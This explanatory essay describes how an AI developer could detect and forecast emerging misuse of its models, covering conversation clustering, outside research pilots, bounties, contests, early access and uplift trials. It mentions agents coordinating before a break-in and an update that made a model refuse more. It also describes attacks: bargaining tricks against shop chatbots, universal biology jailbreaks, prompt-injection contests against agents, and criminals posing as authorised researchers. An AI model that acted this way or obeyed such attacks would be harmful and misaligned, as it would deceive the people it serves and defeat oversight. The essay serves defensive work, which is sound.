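According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's investigators detect suspicious activity, look into it, identify who is responsible where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, improve the safeguards and share what they have learned. These steps work for dealing with a particular offender, but an early-warning team must also estimate how fast a practice is spreading and check later whether the estimate was right.

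An early-warning programme has six steps, which are to collect reports, sort them, reproduce the behaviour they describe, estimate how far it has spread, respond, and review. Suppose a user tells a developer that people are using agents to argue with online shops' customer-service chatbots until the chatbots grant undeserved refunds.

When a user reports a practice, the team records the date, the model, the tools and whether the user saw it happen or only heard about it. An analyst then sorts the report by whether the practice is new, how much harm it would do if it became common and whether victims could undo the damage. The analyst should escalate reports of severe harm on weaker evidence than reports of minor harm.

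To reproduce the finding, the team builds a dummy shop and runs the trick 30 times. It also tries an older model and a plain request without the trick. If the plain request works just as well, blocking the trick will achieve nothing. Thirty failures would not prove that the trick never works, because a trick that works 10% of the time has about a 4% chance of failing all 30 attempts.

The team next searches usage records to estimate how far the trick has spread. Suppose it finds 4 unrelated accounts using the trick in the first week, 9 in the second and 20 in the third. If that growth continued, more than 200 accounts would be using it three weeks later and more than 1,000 after five weeks, so work on a fix that takes three weeks to build should start now. A forecast from three data points is crude, and some of the growth may come from analysts getting better at spotting the trick, so the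 analysts should rerun their latest search on the earlier weeks.

The developer can respond by retraining the model, adding a classifier, closing accounts, warning the shops, or waiting and counting again. It should settle in advance who decides and by when. At OpenAI, some testers felt uneasy about the sycophantic GPT-4o update before its release, and staff saw agents coordinating before the Hugging Face break-in, but the company went ahead both times. Requiring one named person to act on each warning within a week, or explain in writing why not, would keep warnings from lapsing, though that person could still make the wrong decision.

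In the review, perhaps three months later, the team scores its forecast in the register and asks whether the warning changed what the developer did, because even an accurate forecast is a waste of effort if nobody acts differently.

### Sources of observations

| Channel | What it shows | Who controls it | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped summaries of conversations | Common uses across a product | Developer | Designing questions and reviewing results | Practices with few users |
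| Investigations of accounts | Suspicious patterns and who is behind them | Developer | Skilled investigators | People using other companies' models or downloaded ones |
| Bug bounties | Ways round a particular safeguard | Developer | Rewards and vetting | Anything outside the test |
| Public contests | Many attacks on many models | Organisers and participating developers | Prizes and computing power | Harms the organisers didn't list |
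| Early access | What a model can do before release | Developer | Computing power and testers' time | Uses that testers don't think of |
| Interviews and panels | Motives, failures and use of several companies' models | Whoever runs them | Interviewers and payments | What people hide or fail to notice |

Developers control most of these channels, so outsiders usually learn only what a developer decides to share.

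### Summarising conversations without reading them

Anthropic's system for studying conversations in bulk, now called Anthropic Insights, began as Clio. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A model reads each conversation and, leaving out private details, answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.

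The k-means algorithm then sorts the answers into a set number of groups. It places a centre for each group, assigns every answer to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its answers, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. A model writes a title and summary for each group, and another check removes any group whose summary contains private information. Analysts see the summaries and the size of each group, but not the conversations.

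Clio is cheap to run, at about $49 per 100,000 conversations. In a test on nearly 20,000 synthetic conversations with known topics, it put 94% in the right category.

To protect privacy, Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts, so it can miss new practices. Suppose the minimum is 50 conversations and one conversation in 10,000 involves a new practice. A sample of 250,000 would contain about 25 examples, which Clio would discard even if it grouped them all together. Doubling the sample would produce about 50, but Clio would still discard them if they all came from one account. A heavy user's invention can therefore stay hidden until other people copy it, which reduces the lead time.

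Clustering can also hide rare practices within larger groups. K-means assigns every conversation to the nearest cluster centre, so 25 unusual conversations may be grouped with 3,000 ordinary ones under a summary that doesn't mention them. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

Anthropic relaxes these rules for safety work. It drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. It found a network of accounts producing spam for search engines this way, although no single conversation broke its usage rules. Staff review suspicious groups before closing any accounts. Anthropic also compared Clio's results with those of existing safety classifiers, and found that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit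 text and wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

These systems raise a question of consent, because accepting a company's terms is not the same as volunteering for a study. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that users may find Clio invasive, and rely on privacy protections and openness about how it works to address this. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested the protections in *CLIOPATRA*, using a local copy of Clio and invented medical conversations. By planting conversations of their own, they recovered a target's medical history in up to 65% of cases, knowing only the person's age, gender and one symptom.

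Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because an outsider would not know when researchers were sampling conversations or what they were studying, and random sampling would have to pick up enough of the planted conversations. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design, which leaves the difficulty of planting enough conversations as the main defence. They want mathematical privacy guarantees, which Tamkin and colleagues say are hard to apply to written summaries.

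The disagreement is a good reason to require more consent for more detailed study. A developer could summarise all users' conversations in aggregate, study individuals only if they agree, and investigate accounts without consent only where it has specific evidence of harm. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) recommends tools that let users donate their records to researchers. Donated records are better suited to studying new techniques than to studying crime, because fraudsters won't donate theirs.

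Heavy users who dislike monitoring can move to an open-weight model they run themselves. Clear limits on monitoring give honest users less reason to leave. Those limits won't stop criminals from leaving, so a developer also needs reports from victims and its own tests of whether a known abuse works on open-weight models.

### What outside researchers could learn in Anthropic's pilot

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude usage, each covering about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The groups were Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR.

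The researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation, such as what kind of guidance the person wanted. They received the groups and counts but never saw a conversation. They could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic, which could object only on grounds of privacy, safety, confidential information or accuracy. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says that the data excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, so the pilot could not cover agents that businesses had built on Claude. METR's sample of Claude Code sessions included only people who had let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

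The Stanford group found that in more than half of conversations, people delegated consequential work, which affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. The Oxford group found that people tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed. METR's early results suggest that newer models save users more time than older ones.

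The Stanford result is a useful early signal about ordinary users because it suggests that mistakes in legal or financial advice could affect more people than developers had assumed. However, none of these findings identifies a new capability or form of misuse.

The pilot also showed that a badly worded question can easily mislead. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations in which they could check the answers. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's records, so some questions that had worked there produced misleading groups on the real data. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions from the results because it suspected the wording was faulty.

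If a question about harm requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even when nothing went wrong, so Anthropic recommends including an answer such as "nothing notable". It also warns against using the size of these groups to measure how common a harm is, because two runs on the same data will divide it differently. An early-warning team should use the groups to get ideas about which practices to count, then count each one with a separate yes-or-no question.

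Anthropic withheld or altered between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study. It shared most descriptions of what people had attempted but removed those that described how they got round safeguards. This avoided spreading the methods, but it also removed the material most useful to someone studying new jailbreaks. Vetted researchers could examine that material under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the number of methods they found and how fast each was spreading.

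The pilot, whose partnerships began in February, was too slow for early warning. Anthropic says that protecting users' privacy and the researchers' independence made it slow and expensive to run. Each study also drew a new random sample, so nobody could follow the same people to see whether they later adopted heavy users' habits.

Future studies may be even less able to detect new practices. Privacy testers at Imperial College London could not identify any user, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group. This will improve privacy, but new practices will take longer to appear in the results. The pilot shows that outsiders can check a developer's claims about its users, but an early-warning programme would need a faster way to find new practices.

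### Bounties and contests

Some users keep a discovery secret because it is worth more to them that way, but a reward can make them willing to report it. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer five restricted biology questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made this a continuing private programme for newer models and doubled the reward to $50,000.

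Users can exaggerate more easily in open-ended reports than on a fixed test, where a prompt either gets the answers or doesn't. A programme that pays informants should therefore pay them the same amount each month, whatever they report, and add a bonus only after its own staff have reproduced a finding.

OpenAI vets applicants, who must sign an agreement not to disclose what they find. This keeps dangerous methods from spreading, but, as with any private reporting of jailbreaks, the public can't judge the safeguards unless the developer publishes the number of attempts and successes.

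Public contests attract far more attempts. In a month-long contest in spring 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models and succeeded about 62,000 times, according to Gray Swan (2025), the company that ran it with AISI. Prizes totalled $171,800, or less than $3 per successful attack, although many successes were probably variations on the same idea.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse another Gray Swan contest, in which people tried to hijack agents through prompt injection. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts, and that at least one attempt succeeded against each of the 13 models. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not reliably more secure.

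Attacks that worked on the more secure models were especially likely to work on the less secure ones, but not the other way round. Organisers with limited money should therefore pay the most for attacks on the most secure model, then try the successful ones on the others.

Contests measure how well models withstand attacks, but not how often criminals attempt them. They also concentrate on harms the organisers already have in mind, as in the spring 2025 contest, which had 44 target behaviours. A prize for a harm that isn't on the list would be harder to judge but would suit an early-warning programme better.

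### Early access and legal protection

Giving vetted outsiders a model before release can reveal a problem while the developer still has time to fix it. But Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers were getting days instead of weeks for testing. Testers often shared a single connection with a cap on use, and larger tests were becoming too expensive.

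These limits greatly reduce the chance of finding rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 attempts, a tester making 2,000 attempts a day has a 95% chance of seeing it within 15 days, but only a 45% chance within three.

Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testers have to stay on a company's "good side" because it gives them access voluntarily. That dependence could discourage them from publishing criticism. A contract could guarantee a minimum testing period, enough computing power and the right to publish. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing company Apollo Research, argues that a model can already cause harm during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face break-in supports this, so some outside testing should start well before a release date.

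Researchers who test public models without an invitation risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that developers make two voluntary commitments. One would protect good-faith research from legal action if the researchers follow established practice for disclosing security flaws, and the other would protect their accounts from closure. Under the proposal, companies would not have sole discretion to decide who acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had that discretion at the time.

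Protection for researchers should depend on what they do, because criminals will also claim to be researchers. Both the extortionist and the state espionage group of 2025 told Claude that they were doing authorised security work. A developer could require researchers to register their tests in advance, attack only systems they own or have permission to test, and report findings privately. An independent panel could settle disputes. The extortionist, who had real victims, would not have met these conditions.

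### Interviews and standing panels

Usage records show what people did, but not why, or what they tried with another company's model. Interviews can provide this information. Anthropic has used an AI interviewer to ask almost 81,000 people in 159 countries how AI has affected them and what they want from it. Anthropic tells participants beforehand how it plans to use their responses. It may also combine the responses with aggregated summaries of how the same people use Claude, which would let researchers compare what people say with what they do.

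Anthropic says its safety staff may review an interview if it is flagged for breaking the usage policy. A developer can hardly ignore evidence of a serious crime, but this rule gives people a reason to hide questionable discoveries. A university or non-profit group could run the interviews instead and tell the developer about the methods without naming the people who described them. It would have to state any exceptions to this confidentiality at the start, such as a planned attack, so that nobody confesses because of a promise it can't keep.

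A survey of 81,000 people measures opinions well, but it won't track inventions as they develop. A standing panel could interview the same 200 people every month, half of them lead users found by referral and half chosen at random. It could keep following members who moved to a downloaded model, if they agreed to keep talking. The interviews would also record failures, which people rarely publish.

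### Testing for real added harm

A reproduced finding shows that a model can do something harmful. The developer still needs to know whether people can do more harm with the model than without it. Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring this with a ratio:

U = performance of people using AI ÷ performance of people using ordinary tools

A ratio of 1 means AI adds nothing, and 5 means people perform five times as well with it. If nobody succeeds without AI but some people succeed with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as grounds for the highest scrutiny. In a small study, however, this can easily happen by chance. If 5% of people could succeed unaided, a group of 20 would contain no successes 36% of the time. Researchers should therefore report the number of successes in each group as well as the ratio.

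Testing a heavy user's trick requires an extra group, because the trick may add nothing to what the model already does. In the refund example, suppose 100 people try to cheat the dummy shop with ordinary tools, 100 use the model as they normally would, and 100 use the model with written instructions for the trick. If 10, 20 and 40 succeed, respectively, the model doubles the success rate and the trick doubles it again. If only 20 people in the third group succeeded, the developer could give the trick a low priority.

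Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon or attack a hospital, so they need safe substitute tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend first checking that performance on a substitute predicts performance on similar tasks.

Two studies of biology from 2026 show how much the choice of task matters. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that model the production of a virus. Of those with access to language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The ratio is 0.79, but it is based on nine successes, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't rule out that the models more than doubled the success rate. The group with models also did somewhat better on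 four of the five individual tasks.

By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them. The tasks were done entirely on a computer, whereas laboratory work also requires manual skill and the right materials. A developer that tested only written answers could therefore greatly overestimate the practical danger.

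Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the models' full capability. More use may not close this gap. In the laboratory trial, people who used more tokens per session were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect.

Who should take part in a test depends on its purpose. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), most of the experts interviewed wanted participants to have training or experience with AI when a study measures the most a model could enable. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more than help for novices and will come first. An early-warning programme should test both skilled people and novices, to learn how much harm a new method could do and whether written instructions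 are enough for it to spread.

These trials take months to produce results, and a developer can't leave a dangerous method unblocked for that long. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a 157-person trial commissioned by AISI, ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026.

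For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of randomised controlled trials of AI. One described a model that began refusing more requests after an unannounced update, which would have made early and late participants hard to compare. Developers can prevent this by keeping a fixed version available to researchers. Another expert warned that finding no effect on one route to harm doesn't rule out harm by other routes. A trial measures how well people use AI now, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how well they will use it over the next few years.

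To save time, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running a new trial when the prediction crosses a danger threshold. This could help rank models, but the laboratory results show that a model can score well on benchmarks and still provide little practical benefit.

Researchers also disagree about how much evidence to require. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a statistical significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, to avoid announcing effects that aren't real. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer 0.05, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. To have a 95% chance of detecting a real effect, a study needs about 50% more participants at the stricter threshold. A developer can add a temporary safeguard when a result meets the looser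 threshold, but wait until it meets the stricter one before publicly claiming that its model makes people more dangerous.
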